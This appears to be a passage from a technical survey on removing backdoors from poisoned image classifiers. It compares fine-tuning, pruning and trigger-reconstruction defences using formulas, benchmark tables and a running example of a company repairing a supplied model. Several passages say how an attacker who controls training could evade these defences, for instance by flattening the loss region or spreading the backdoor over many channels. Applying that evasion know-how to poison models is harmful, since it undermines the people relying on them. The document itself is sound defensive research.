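Seen images preserved clean accuracy best with every defence, but for some attacks they left more of the backdoor in place, most clearly when fine-tuning against Blended. The bound on how far the weights move helps explain why. The poisoned model already fits the images it was trained on, so the gradients are small and the weights stay near their starting point. Unseen images produce larger errors, which move the weights further. This can remove the backdoor, but it can also reduce clean accuracy.

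Unfamiliar images don't always help remove a backdoor. When seen images already removed one well, the other image sources sometimes lowered the attack success rate (ASR) further and sometimes raised it.

The source of the clean images also matters when comparing experiments. Xu and colleagues took theirs from the training data, the kind least likely to change the weights, which may explain some of the fine-tuning failures in their table. A defender with 2,500 images held out from training might do better.

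The next table gives the clean accuracy (%) of CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets backdoor after repair with unseen data. FST is Feature Shift Tuning, the method of Min and colleagues. NPD adds one small layer to the network and trains it. The last column uses a correction described below.

| Defence | Reserved | Brightness-shifted | Synthetic | External | External, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
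| Fine-tuning | 88.72 | 88.23 | 86.19 | 76.42 | 85.06 |
| FT-SAM | 90.20 | 89.72 | 87.82 | 79.66 | 86.99 |
| FST | 86.53 | 86.31 | 85.04 | 77.55 | 84.35 |
| SAU | 86.79 | 87.58 | 88.50 | 79.87 | 83.98 |
| ANP | 89.03 | 86.91 | 88.44 | 82.74 | 86.48 |
| NPD | 87.85 | 87.58 | 87.30 | 84.33 | 86.06 |

The ASR was below 4% in all of these cases, so the source of the clean data affected the model's usefulness far more than it affected the removal of the backdoor. But BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate is easy to remove, so the table can't show how well external images work against a harder attack.

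Moving from reserved to external images lowered accuracy by 12.3 points for plain fine-tuning, 6.3 for ANP and 3.5 for NPD. ANP and NPD change less of the model, which again limits the damage that unsuitable images can do. Synthetic images did surprisingly well, and with SAU they gave higher accuracy than reserved ones. A defender who can't obtain more real images could therefore try good synthetic ones before downloading external ones, at least for classes as simple as those in CIFAR-10.

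### Adjusting unfamiliar images to the model

Wei and colleagues propose a correction called Guided Input Calibration. Before the repair, it changes each clean image slightly so that the poisoned model recognises it more easily. If $f$ is the poisoned model, $\ell$ the loss and $g(x_i)$ the adjusted version of image $x_i$, the method solves

$$\min_g \sum_i \ell\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|g(x_i) - x_i\|_p \leq \delta$$

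In the experiments, $g$ adds a separate pattern to each image, and no pixel value may change by more than 0.1. The method starts with no change to the image and improves the pattern over 100 steps. The defender then runs an ordinary purification method on the adjusted images with their original labels.

Using a poisoned model as a guide is risky because the quickest way to make it more confident that a picture shows an airplane may be to add something like the trigger. Training on such pictures would strengthen the backdoor. The limit $\delta$ is meant to prevent this. It should prevent a bright white square from being added to a dark corner, but it protects less against faint triggers. Wei and colleagues report that the adjusted images did not look like poisoned ones, even for attacks that change images only slightly.

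They also offer a theorem for a classifier with two classes. It concerns an image's features, written as a vector $\phi$. Suppose that no feature vector is longer than $M$, that the last layer has weights $W$, and that the model assigns the same probability $p$ to an adjusted image $g(x)$ and a training image $x'$. Then

$$\|\phi(g(x)) - \phi(x')\|^2 \leq 4M^2 - \frac{4}{\|W\|^2}\left(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2$$

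With $M = 10$ and $\|W\| = 1$, the two feature vectors can be up to 20 apart when $p = 0.5$, about 14.5 when $p = 0.999$ and about 7.8 when $p = 0.9999$. Raising the model's confidence therefore forces the adjusted image closer to something from the training set. But a poisoned model's training set includes triggered images, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that $x'$ is clean, so the evidence that calibration is safe comes from the experiments.

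Calibration recovered most of the accuracy lost by fine-tuning on external images. Accuracy rose by 8.64 points with plain fine-tuning and by 7.33 with FT-SAM. The ASR often rose slightly too, which fits the earlier explanation, because more familiar images move the weights less. For FT-SAM with external images against the Blended attack, calibration raised accuracy from 80.45% to 88.71% and the ASR from 10.07% to 10.47%.

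Calibration can't make up for a clean set that is too far from the task. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM with synthetic images left a BadNets model with 15.39% accuracy. Calibration raised this to 39.62%, whereas Amula and colleagues' poisoned Tiny ImageNet models started at about 57%.

### Poison in the clean set

All of these experiments assume that the clean set contains no poisoned images. Wei and colleagues selected their seen images knowing exactly which training examples the attacker had altered, and they present the results as an upper bound. A real defender would not have that knowledge, and if they drew 2,500 images at random from a dataset with a 10% poisoning rate, about 250 would be poisoned.

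A few poisoned images in the fine-tuning set can be enough to defeat the repair. If 20 of 2,000 images carry the white square and the label "airplane", weakening the backdoor raises the loss on those 20 images, and further training then pushes the model to restore the backdoor. In *Meta-Sift*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested five defences that rely on clean data and found that their performance fell sharply when less than 1% of that data was poisoned.

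The same paper tested whether people or existing automated tools could pick out a sufficiently clean subset. Neither was precise enough, and many selections were worse than random ones. This weakens the case for checking by eye, which can catch a white square or a wrong label but not a faint trigger on a correctly labelled image.

Meta-Sift selects clean images by searching for a split of the dataset in which a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other, then keeping images from the first part. A model trained only on clean images should make large errors on poisoned ones, because their labels or appearance don't follow the usual pattern. Under a wide range of attacks, the method chose subsets with no poisoned images. It assumes that poisoned images differ from the clean distribution, which was true of the attacks tested, but an attacker who knows the method could try to make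 the difference smaller.

Filtering the training data also gives the defender images the model was trained on, which have the drawback that Wei and colleagues found. The company in the running example can't use this method because it doesn't have the training data.

The company can protect itself more simply by collecting images from a source that had no part in the supplier's dataset and labelling them itself. Fresh labels make dirty-label poison harmless. If the images include a cat with a white square and the company labels it "cat", fine-tuning on it works against the backdoor. Fresh labels don't help if the backdoor's target class is "airplane" and the images include an airplane with the square, because "airplane" is the correct label. The company should therefore still look for repeated marks within each class. It should not accept a "clean sample" from the supplier, which may contain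 the same altered images as the training data.

### The budget in the running example

The company divides its 2,500 images evenly by class:

| Purpose | Images | Per class |
|---|---|---|
| repairing the model | 2,000 | 200 |
| choosing settings | 250 | 25 |
| final accuracy check | 250 | 25 |

The company splits the 500 held-back images in half because a setting chosen for its accuracy on certain images will look slightly better on those images than it really is. It uses the second 250 only once, after fixing every setting. Measuring accuracy on 250 images instead of 500 raises the standard error from about 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

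Dunnett and colleagues warn that holding back images to measure accuracy leaves fewer for the repair. But when Xu and colleagues halved the clean set from 2,500 to 1,250 images, the accuracy lost to fine-pruning rose by only 0.7 points. Setting aside 500 images should therefore reduce accuracy by a few tenths of a point, and a company that needs to measure accuracy more precisely can hold back more.

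For plain fine-tuning, the company updates all layers for up to 100 passes over the clean data, or about 1,600 steps in batches of 128. It tries learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 and accepts a drop in accuracy of up to five points. Among settings within that limit, it prefers those that remove backdoors it has planted in copies of the model.

Planting those backdoors also uses up images, because repairing a copy with images it has already trained on would not resemble the real repair. The company can plant the backdoor with 1,000 of its 2,000 repair images and repair the copy with the other 1,000. The real repair then has twice as many images as the rehearsal.

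Before fine-tuning, the company should measure the poisoned model's accuracy on all 2,500 images and compare it with the 91% expected on new CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy near 99% would suggest that the supplier trained on some of these images, so fine-tuning on them may barely change the weights. Accuracy well below 91% would suggest that the images differ from the training data, as external images do. In that case the company can calibrate the 2,000 repair images, but it should leave the other 500 unchanged because users' images will not be calibrated either.

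## Cleaning a model without guessing the trigger: fine-tuning and pruning

Some purification methods don't try to work out what the trigger looks like. They train the poisoned model further on clean images or delete parts of the model, so in principle they apply equally to triggers that are patches, faint pictures or warps. But each method relies on the backdoor being encoded in the weights in a particular way, and can fail on a model where it isn't.

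### Why plain fine-tuning can leave the backdoor in place

Plain fine-tuning lowers only the loss on clean images. A defender who knew the trigger could instead minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{cl}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{cl}$ is the loss on clean images, and $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's target class as the label. $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ is low while the backdoor works, so the defender wants to raise it. Fine-tuning uses only $\mathcal{L}_{cl}$, so its gradient has no term that opposes the backdoor. It works only if learning the clean images a little better happens to disturb the backdoor.

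Fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor for 100 passes on 5% clean data. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. Most of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer barely changed because their gradients were tiny. The gradients were also about the same size for neurons that reacted strongly to the trigger as for the others, so fine-tuning did not target the neurons involved in the backdoor.

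Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, looked at the path that the weights take. They fine-tuned four poisoned models on all the clean data available, so a shortage of images could not explain a failure. They then drew a straight line from the poisoned weights $\theta_{bd}$ through the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{ft}$ and measured both losses along it:

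$$\theta_t = \theta_{bd} + t\,(\theta_{ft} - \theta_{bd}), \qquad 0 \leq t \leq 2$$

At $t = 1$, where fine-tuning stops, the backdoor loss was still low for every attack except BadNets. Somewhat beyond that point, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the attack success rate (ASR) dropped, while the clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too early.

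Their explanation treats the poisoned weights as a minimum of the backdoor loss. Near a minimum the slope is zero, so the curvature determines how fast the loss rises. With $v = \theta_{ft} - \theta_{bd}$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives,

$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta_{bd}) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\, v^{\top} H v$$

Going twice as far therefore raises the backdoor loss four times as much. This argument holds only if the curvature along $v$ is positive, but a minimum can be flat in some directions. Moving the weights in a flat direction leaves the backdoor intact, and an attacker who controls training can make the area around the poisoned weights flat.

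### The effect of the learning rate and the training schedule

Xu and colleagues ran fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) on BackdoorBench models with a 10% poisoning rate. All three methods cleared the backdoor from each of 11 BadNets models, leaving an ASR of 5% or less. Xu and colleagues also tried the methods on 23 models poisoned with Blended, LF, FTrojanNN or Refool, which spread a faint pattern or reflection over the image. Only one of these 69 runs cleared the backdoor.

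A high poisoning rate therefore does not guarantee that fine-tuning will work. Min and colleagues did remove Blended at 10% by fine-tuning, but they used a slightly different network and tried learning rates up to 0.03, whereas BackdoorBench uses 0.01.

The learning rate also affects whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. On 14 BadNets models that Xu and colleagues trained with their own code, fine-tuning removed the backdoor from none at a rate of 0.01, one at 0.02 and all 14 at 0.05. With 500 clean images, Wu and Wang found that doubling the rate from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the ASR of a Blended attack from 47% to 10%, but also doubled the average accuracy loss across six attacks, from 3.5 to 7.0 points.

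The result also depends on how the supplier trained the model. Trainers usually lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, which is called annealing. When Xu and colleagues kept the rate constant instead, the same three methods succeeded against BadNets in only 15 of 33 runs. Against WaNet, the methods succeeded in 21 of 24 runs without annealing and in all 33 with it.

This is evidence against the view that fine-tuning fails only because the model already fits the clean images. Clean twins trained without annealing started 2.6 points less accurate than those trained with it, and the repairs raised their accuracy by about two points. The methods thus had more errors to correct in models trained without annealing, yet they removed the backdoor less often. Apparently, a large change to the weights can still leave the backdoor in place.

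Xu and colleagues looked for the cause by rebuilding their own BadNets models with BackdoorBench's full training recipe. Five of the six defences they tried then worked. When they copied only the benchmark's learning rate, fine-tuning cleaned one of three models and NAD cleaned none, so the original training's learning rate does not fully explain the difference, and they do not name another cause. A company that receives a finished model usually doesn't know its training recipe, so it cannot assume that a fine-tuning setting from a benchmark will work on that model.

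### Copying a fine-tuned teacher

NAD uses fine-tuning to produce a teacher rather than the final model. The defender fine-tunes one copy of the poisoned model on the clean set and freezes it. The defender then trains a second copy of the original poisoned model, the student, to classify the clean images correctly and to respond most strongly to the same parts of each image as the teacher.

To compare the two, NAD computes an attention map at several depths in the network. A layer's output consists of many channels, each a grid of numbers, and the map adds up their squares at every position:

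$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

The training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus $\beta$ times the distance between the teacher's and student's maps, after scaling each map to length one. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, the student trained for ten passes, with a high initial learning rate of 0.1 that was divided by ten after every two passes. With 5% clean data, distillation reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99% to 7%, compared with 37% for fine-tuning and 67% for fine-pruning. It also reduced accuracy by 2.7 points.

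The method assumes that fine-tuning has already weakened the backdoor in the teacher. If it hasn't, the student copies a model that still has the backdoor. This probably explains why NAD and fine-tuning failed together in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. Even with a good teacher, a student trained for too long eventually picks up what remains of the teacher's backdoor. The paper's remedy is to stop training once accuracy on held-out images no longer improves, after about five passes.

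The paper also argues that the summed map can send a training signal to backdoor neurons that clean images do not activate. This can be true only of neurons with some activity on clean images, because if a neuron's output is exactly zero, the gradient of its square is also zero.

A defender who distrusts the fine-tuned teacher can train one from scratch on the clean set, which never had the backdoor. Against BadNets, this lowered the ASR to 3–5%, but the student's accuracy was only 74.5–79.1%, compared to 81.2% when the teacher was fine-tuned. The defender must also choose $\beta$. The researchers set it separately for each attack, which a real defender cannot do, but they suggest raising it until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level.

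### Fine-tuning under weight perturbation

FT-SAM, the method of Zhu and colleagues, tries to make the gradients larger. Before each update it looks for a small change $\epsilon$ to the weights that raises the clean loss as much as possible, then trains the model to have a low loss even with that change:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\epsilon\|_2 \leq \rho} \; \mathcal{L}_{cl}(\theta + \epsilon)$$

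The matrix $T_\theta$ contains the absolute values of the weights, so the perturbation $\epsilon$ can change large weights more than small ones. In each step, the defender uses the gradient on a batch of clean images to find $\epsilon$, then computes a second gradient at the perturbed weights and uses it to update the original weights. A poisoned model may have almost no clean loss at its own weights but a considerable loss at the perturbed ones, so training still has a loss to reduce.

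FT-SAM changes each weight in proportion to its gradient times the square of the weight. With equal gradients, a weight of 2 moves 16 times as far as a weight of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues chose this rule because the neurons that react most to a trigger tended to have large weights in the models they examined. FT-SAM relies on that correlation to direct most of the change at the backdoor.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate and 5% clean data, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR to 2.5%, with an average accuracy of 92.1%. Fine-tuning with the same learning rate and number of passes gave an average ASR of 38.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM's average ASR was 1.2%, but accuracy fell by about four points.

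The advantage shrinks at low poisoning rates. Min and colleagues tested a simplified version of FT-SAM in 19 CIFAR-10 settings with poisoning rates of 0.3% to 5%. The average ASR after the defence was 22%, and the highest was 84%, against the label-consistent attack at a 0.5% poisoning rate.

FT-SAM also performs poorly against an attacker who uses the same kind of training to place the poisoned model in a flat region of the loss. Wei, Liu and Zha tested this with attacks of increasing strength. At the strongest setting, FT-SAM left an ASR of 55% for BadNets and 92% for Blended, compared with 71% and 82% for plain fine-tuning. The attacker must control training, so someone who only supplies poisoned data could not carry out the attack directly.

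### Pushing the last layer away from its old weights

Feature Shift Tuning (FST), the method of Min and colleagues, makes a large change compulsory. It splits the network into the earlier layers, with weights $\theta$, which compute an image's features, and the last layer, with weights $w$, which turns them into a class. The defender replaces the last layer with random weights and trains the whole network on

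$$\min_{\theta,\, w} \; \mathcal{L}_{cl}(\theta, w) + \alpha\,\langle w, w_0 \rangle \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\|_2 = \|w_0\|_2$$

where $w_0$ is the old last layer. The inner product $\langle w, w_0 \rangle$ is large when the two layers point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. Adding it to the loss turns the new layer away from the old one, and the earlier layers then have to rearrange their features to keep classifying clean images correctly. The constraint fixes the layer's length, since otherwise training could make the inner product ever more negative just by enlarging the weights. The defender enforces it by rescaling $w$ after every step.

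In the 19 low-rate settings, FST with 2% clean data and ten passes left an average ASR of 0.5% and a maximum of 3.1%, while average accuracy fell by one point to 93.1%. Training the whole network from a random last layer without the inner-product term left an average ASR of 43.9%. On CIFAR-10, then, the random start was not enough, and the low ASR depended mainly on the push away from $w_0$. On Tiny ImageNet, with a pretrained transformer, the random start alone reduced the average ASR to 1.9%. FST lowered it to 0.2%, but accuracy was 5.5 points below that of the poisoned models.

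Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3) starts from a similar idea. Having found that fine-tuning stops too close to the poisoned weights, Wei and colleagues look for the most distant weights that still perform well on clean images:

$$\max_\theta \; d(\theta, \theta_{bd}) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{cl}(\theta) \leq \epsilon$$

Three difficulties stand in the way of solving this directly. A network that moves far in every layer overfits a small clean set, so D3 measures distance only in the fully connected layers. Multiplying all the weights of the last layer by the same number creates distance without changing which class scores highest, so D3 fixes the length of these weights. And the limit on clean loss is hard to enforce exactly, so D3 turns it into a penalty. For a network with a single fully connected layer $w$, the defender solves

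$$\min_{\theta,\, w} \; -\|w - w_0\| + \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{cl}(\theta, w) - \epsilon\big) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\| = \|w_0\|$$

The default settings are $\lambda = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. A loss of 0.1 means the model gives the correct class a probability of about 90%. When the loss is below 0.1, the penalty is zero and training only increases the distance.

FST and D3 are closer than their descriptions suggest. When both layers have the same length,

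$$\|w - w_0\|^2 = 2\|w_0\|^2 - 2\langle w, w_0 \rangle$$

so increasing the distance is the same as decreasing the inner product. The methods differ mainly in their starting point and in how they protect accuracy. FST starts from a random last layer and keeps lowering the clean loss, whereas D3 starts from the poisoned one and stops lowering the loss once it is small enough. The main comparison by Wei and colleagues does not include FST, so it doesn't show which approach works better.

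D3 reduced the ASR of Blended to 0.2% at poisoning rates of both 10% and 1%. In the flat-region test, the ASR was at most 2.7%. But the penalty has to stay moderate. Raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 40 improved accuracy on the Blended model only from 92.3% to 92.8% and left an ASR of 23%, so a defender who tuned $\lambda$ for clean accuracy would keep much of the backdoor. The limit $\epsilon$ matters less, since the average ASR over three attacks stayed below 1% for every value from 0 to 0.5.

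Both methods directly change only the last layer and leave the clean loss to change the earlier layers. If those layers still give a cat image with the trigger the same features as an airplane, any last layer that recognises airplanes will classify the cat as one. The methods therefore work only if rearranging the features separates the two. It did in the attacks tested, but a supplier who controls training could try to build a backdoor that survives a new last layer. Such a backdoor would test D3 more directly than the flat-region attack does.

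### Adjusting neurons instead of weights

To reduce overfitting on a small clean set, *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) keeps the weights fixed and gives each neuron one multiplier, or mask, that scales its incoming weights. The mask can range from a minimum that depends on the layer up to 1, which leaves the neuron unchanged.

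They train the masks using MixUp, a technique that blends images and their labels. For example, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 truck". This discourages the model from reacting strongly to a faint pattern on top of an image.

The method involves no search for a trigger, but its theoretical justification limits the trigger's size. For a fully connected network with two classes, Karim and colleagues show that, up to a second-order approximation, the MixUp loss is at least as large as the loss on triggered images with their true labels. Lowering the first should then keep the second low. This holds only if the trigger changes the image by no more than

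$$\varepsilon = \min_i \; R_i\, c_x\, \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\, \sqrt{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in an image, $c_x$ is a lower bound on how bright the images are, and $\lambda$ is now the share of the first image in a mixture. $R_i$ is the cosine of the angle between image $i$ and the gradient of the model's output with respect to that image.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If $R_i = 0.1$ for every image, $c_x = 0.5$ and the average mixture is half and half, the limit is about 1.4. A white three-by-three-pixel square on a black corner changes 27 values from 0 to 1, a change of size $\sqrt{27}$, or about 5.2. Because 5.2 exceeds the limit, the theorem would not cover this change, although the method might still remove it in practice.

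### Pruning inactive neurons

Pruning removes a neuron by setting its mask to zero. Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that are least active on clean images, then fine-tunes the rest of the network. It assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that stay inactive on clean images. The original method prunes only the last convolutional layer.

In three models that Liu and colleagues attacked, the attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply only after they had deleted 68% to 82% of the pruned layer's neurons, when accuracy on clean inputs was still close to its original level. Before any fine-tuning, pruning until clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4% reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

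Pruning and fine-tuning remove different parts of the backdoor. Pruning can delete a neuron that outputs zero on every clean image, whereas fine-tuning on those images cannot change the neuron's incoming weights because they receive no gradient. Some neurons respond to both clean and triggered inputs, and fine-tuning can change these without losing what they contribute on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues added fine-tuning after building an attack that concentrates the backdoor in neurons the network also needs for clean inputs.

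Clean and backdoor behaviour can also share neurons without such an attack. In the NAD experiments, fine-pruning left BadNets with an attack success rate of 99.7%. The paper suggests this is probably because the network's last convolutional layer has too few neurons to keep the two behaviours separate. Increasing the clean data from 5% to 20% hardly helped.

The choice of layers also matters. Xu and colleagues pruned between 10% and 95% of only the last convolutional layer in their own BadNets models, and none of the 88 runs removed the backdoor. Pruning 30% of the channels across most layers removed it from all 14 models, while pruning 20% removed it from only ten.

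### Pruning sensitive neurons

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) chooses which neurons to prune by their sensitivity instead of their activity. Wu and Wang multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by numbers slightly above or below 1, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Under changes of the same size, poisoned models made more errors than a clean model and mostly predicted the attacker's target class, even though no image contained a trigger. This is probably because a small increase in the weights can activate a backdoor neuron that is normally inactive on clean images.

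ANP uses this to find the neurons to delete. It gives each neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m} \Big[ \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{cl}(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n} \mathcal{L}_{cl}\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big) \Big]$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of all $n$ neurons, $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the harmful changes, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's own factor. The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst small change. Lowering the mask of a sensitive neuron reduces the second term. The defender then deletes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP has far fewer numbers to fit.

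With 500 clean images, ANP brought the ASR of six attacks to 4% or less and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average. Other researchers got less consistent results. Against SIG, Wu and Wang report an ASR of 0.3% after ANP, but Wei and colleagues report 36% and Zhu and colleagues 97%. When the backdoor neurons are no more sensitive than neurons the model needs, no threshold can separate them. Differences in how researchers train the models and choose the threshold may also explain part of the gap.

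ANP does not require fine-tuning, but a defender can add it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, ANP alone left the LF attack with an ASR of 26%. Plain fine-tuning afterwards raised it to 63%, whereas FT-SAM lowered it to 4%. Training a pruned model on clean images can therefore partly restore its backdoor. ANP's published code works on batch-normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's values during training, so Min and colleagues could not run it directly on a transformer that had no such layers.

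### Pruning without data

Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), the method that needs no images, scores each channel by its Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the channel's output can change for a given change in its input. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) reports that channels with high constants tend to be those whose outputs change most when an image carries a trigger. The assumption is that a backdoor has to amplify a small trigger into a large effect.

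The defender estimates the constant $\sigma_k$ of every channel $k$ from its weights. Within each layer, the defender calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of these values, and deletes the channels with

$$\sigma_k > \mu + u\,s$$

If a layer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a cutoff of $u = 3$ removes every channel above 1.6.

An outlier test works only if outliers are rare. Suppose a share $p$ of a layer's channels carries the backdoor and has one high value, while the rest have one low value. The high channels then lie $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean. With $p = 0.02$ this is 7, but with $p = 0.1$ it is exactly 3, so a cutoff of 3 deletes nothing. An attacker who controls training could therefore try to spread the backdoor over more channels. A trigger that changes the whole image may also need less amplification than a small patch. CLP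 could also delete a channel that has a high value because the task requires it.

### Comparing the methods on the same attacks

Wei and colleagues tested most of these methods on CIFAR-10 models with a 10% poisoning rate and 5% clean data. The table gives the ASR (%) after each repair. In the Input-aware attack, the trigger differs from image to image.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | NAD | FT-SAM | D3 | Fine-pruning | ANP |
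|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03 | 1.48 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 0.74 | 57.13 | 4.88 |
| Blended | 99.92 | 96.11 | 97.69 | 11.61 | 0.22 | 99.26 | 84.88 |
| WaNet | 89.73 | 17.10 | 22.98 | 1.31 | 0.04 | 1.09 | 2.22 |
| LF | 99.28 | 78.44 | 47.83 | 6.89 | 1.31 | 98.97 | 39.99 |
| Input-aware | 98.26 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.32 |

The methods differ most on the Blended and LF attacks. FT-SAM and D3, which force larger changes to the weights, do much better there than plain fine-tuning and both forms of pruning.

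Individual entries are less reliable than this pattern. Zhu and colleagues used the same benchmark, network, poisoning rate and amount of clean data, but report that fine-pruning left an ASR of 0.8% for BadNets and 8.3% for Blended. They also found that plain fine-tuning left 65.9% for Input-aware, compared with 1.7% in the table. The sensitivity to training that Xu and colleagues found makes such gaps less surprising. A single figure for one attack is therefore weak evidence for choosing one method over another.

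### The choice in the running example

Almost any of these methods might remove the white square, but the company doesn't know that its trigger is a white square. It needs a method that also works against Blended and at poisoning rates down to 0.5%, the lowest in its threat model. FST is the best match, because Min and colleagues tested it at that rate with only 1,000 clean images, and the company has 2,000 for the repair. The company starts with their CIFAR-10 settings ($\alpha = 0.2$, an initial learning rate of 0.01 and ten passes). It also runs D3 with default settings on a second copy of the model.

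The company compares the two on backdoors that it plants itself. Its 250 held-back images are too few to distinguish methods whose accuracy differs by one point. It should plant each backdoor with more than one learning rate and number of passes, because how the model was trained on an attacker's data affects how hard the backdoor is to remove. If D3 removes the planted backdoors at $\lambda = 10$ but lowers accuracy slightly more than the company would like, raising $\lambda$ to recover half a point is not worth it.

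## Cleaning a model by reconstructing or bounding the trigger

Fine-tuning and pruning do not use the triggered image $g(x, \Delta)$. Other methods train the model to answer correctly despite a substitute for the trigger, such as a small patch, a faint pattern or a shift in the network's features. Every substitute relies on an assumption about the real trigger, and the method may fail if that assumption is false.

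### Neural Cleanse: the smallest patch

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target class. In a clean model, a single patch that makes the model classify every cat, ship and truck as an airplane has to cover much of the image. In a poisoned model whose target class is airplane, the trigger already has this effect, so the smallest patch that works is no larger than the trigger.

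The defender searches for such a patch for each class $k$. A patch has a pattern $p$ of colours and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta((1-m)\odot x_i + m \odot p),\; k\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The first term makes the model assign the patched images to class $k$. The second keeps the patch small, because $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of all the mask values. During the search, the defender adjusts $\lambda$ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

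For this method to work, the trigger must be roughly the same on every image, because $m$ and $p$ do not depend on $i$, and it must be small, because the objective penalises large masks.

The outlier test adds the assumption that most classes are not targets. Let $s_k$ be the size of the mask for class $k$. The test measures how far each size lies from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of all the sizes from their median:

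$$a_k = \frac{|s_k - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

The defender flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and $a_k$ exceeds 2. Suppose the ten masks in the running example have sizes 9, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 84, and the mask of size 9 belongs to "airplane". The median is 71 and the MAD is 7, so $a_k$ is 6.0 for "airplane" and 1.1 for the class with the next smallest mask.

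To repair the model, Wang and colleagues took clean images equal to 10% of the training set (or the whole training set, for one small face dataset), put the reconstructed patch on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned for one pass. Across six poisoned models, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%, and accuracy dropped by no more than 3.6 points. In all four BadNets models, the same training without the patch left the ASR above 93%, so the reduction there depended on the patch.

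Retraining with a reconstructed patch can work even if the patch does not match the trigger. In one face recogniser, the attacker's square had a mask size of 3,481, while the reconstructed patch had a size of 311 and lay in a different part of the image. Retraining with this patch still reduced the ASR to 3.7%. But when Wang and colleagues used the same patch to choose neurons to prune, the attacker's square still worked 87.3% of the time. The ASR measured with the patch fell to 10.1%, so a defender who tested only the patch would have thought the pruning had mostly succeeded.

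### Large, many-target and input-specific triggers

A large trigger produces a large mask, which no longer stands out. If the "airplane" mask in the example had a size of 52 instead of 9, it would score 1.8 and would not be flagged. On German traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could no longer detect a white square once it was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image.

Faint triggers that cover the whole image also have a large mask size. A three-by-three square has a mask size of 9. A Blended trigger that replaces 20% of every pixel in a 32-by-32 image has a mask size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, although a person may find it harder to see. In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models backdoored with Blended and SIG triggers. It flagged no class in either model and returned both unchanged, with ASRs of 99.9% and 98.3%.

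The outlier test also fails when many classes are targets. Suppose five of the ten classes are targets, with mask sizes of 8, 9, 9, 10 and 11, and the other five have sizes of 66, 70, 72, 75 and 78. The median is 38.5, and no target class scores above 0.7. In the traffic-sign experiments, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets, but the search still found the right patches. When all 43 classes were targets, retraining with all 43 patches reduced the average ASR to 2.8%. A defender who suspects many targets can therefore skip the outlier test and retrain with every class's patch, although this reduces accuracy somewhat if the model is clean.

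No single patch can reproduce a trigger that differs from image to image, but the model may also respond to some fixed patch, so the results are hard to predict. Wei and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of SSBA, an input-specific attack, from 98% to 0.6%. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* reports that Neural Cleanse left the ASR of SSBA unchanged at 97%, with the same dataset, type of network and poisoning rate. A small difference in mask sizes can determine whether a class scores above 2, and Neural Cleanse repairs the model only if one does.

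Methods of this kind also fail to detect triggers that are not patterns of pixels, such as a change in an image's style, as Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*.

### I-BAU: one perturbation for all images

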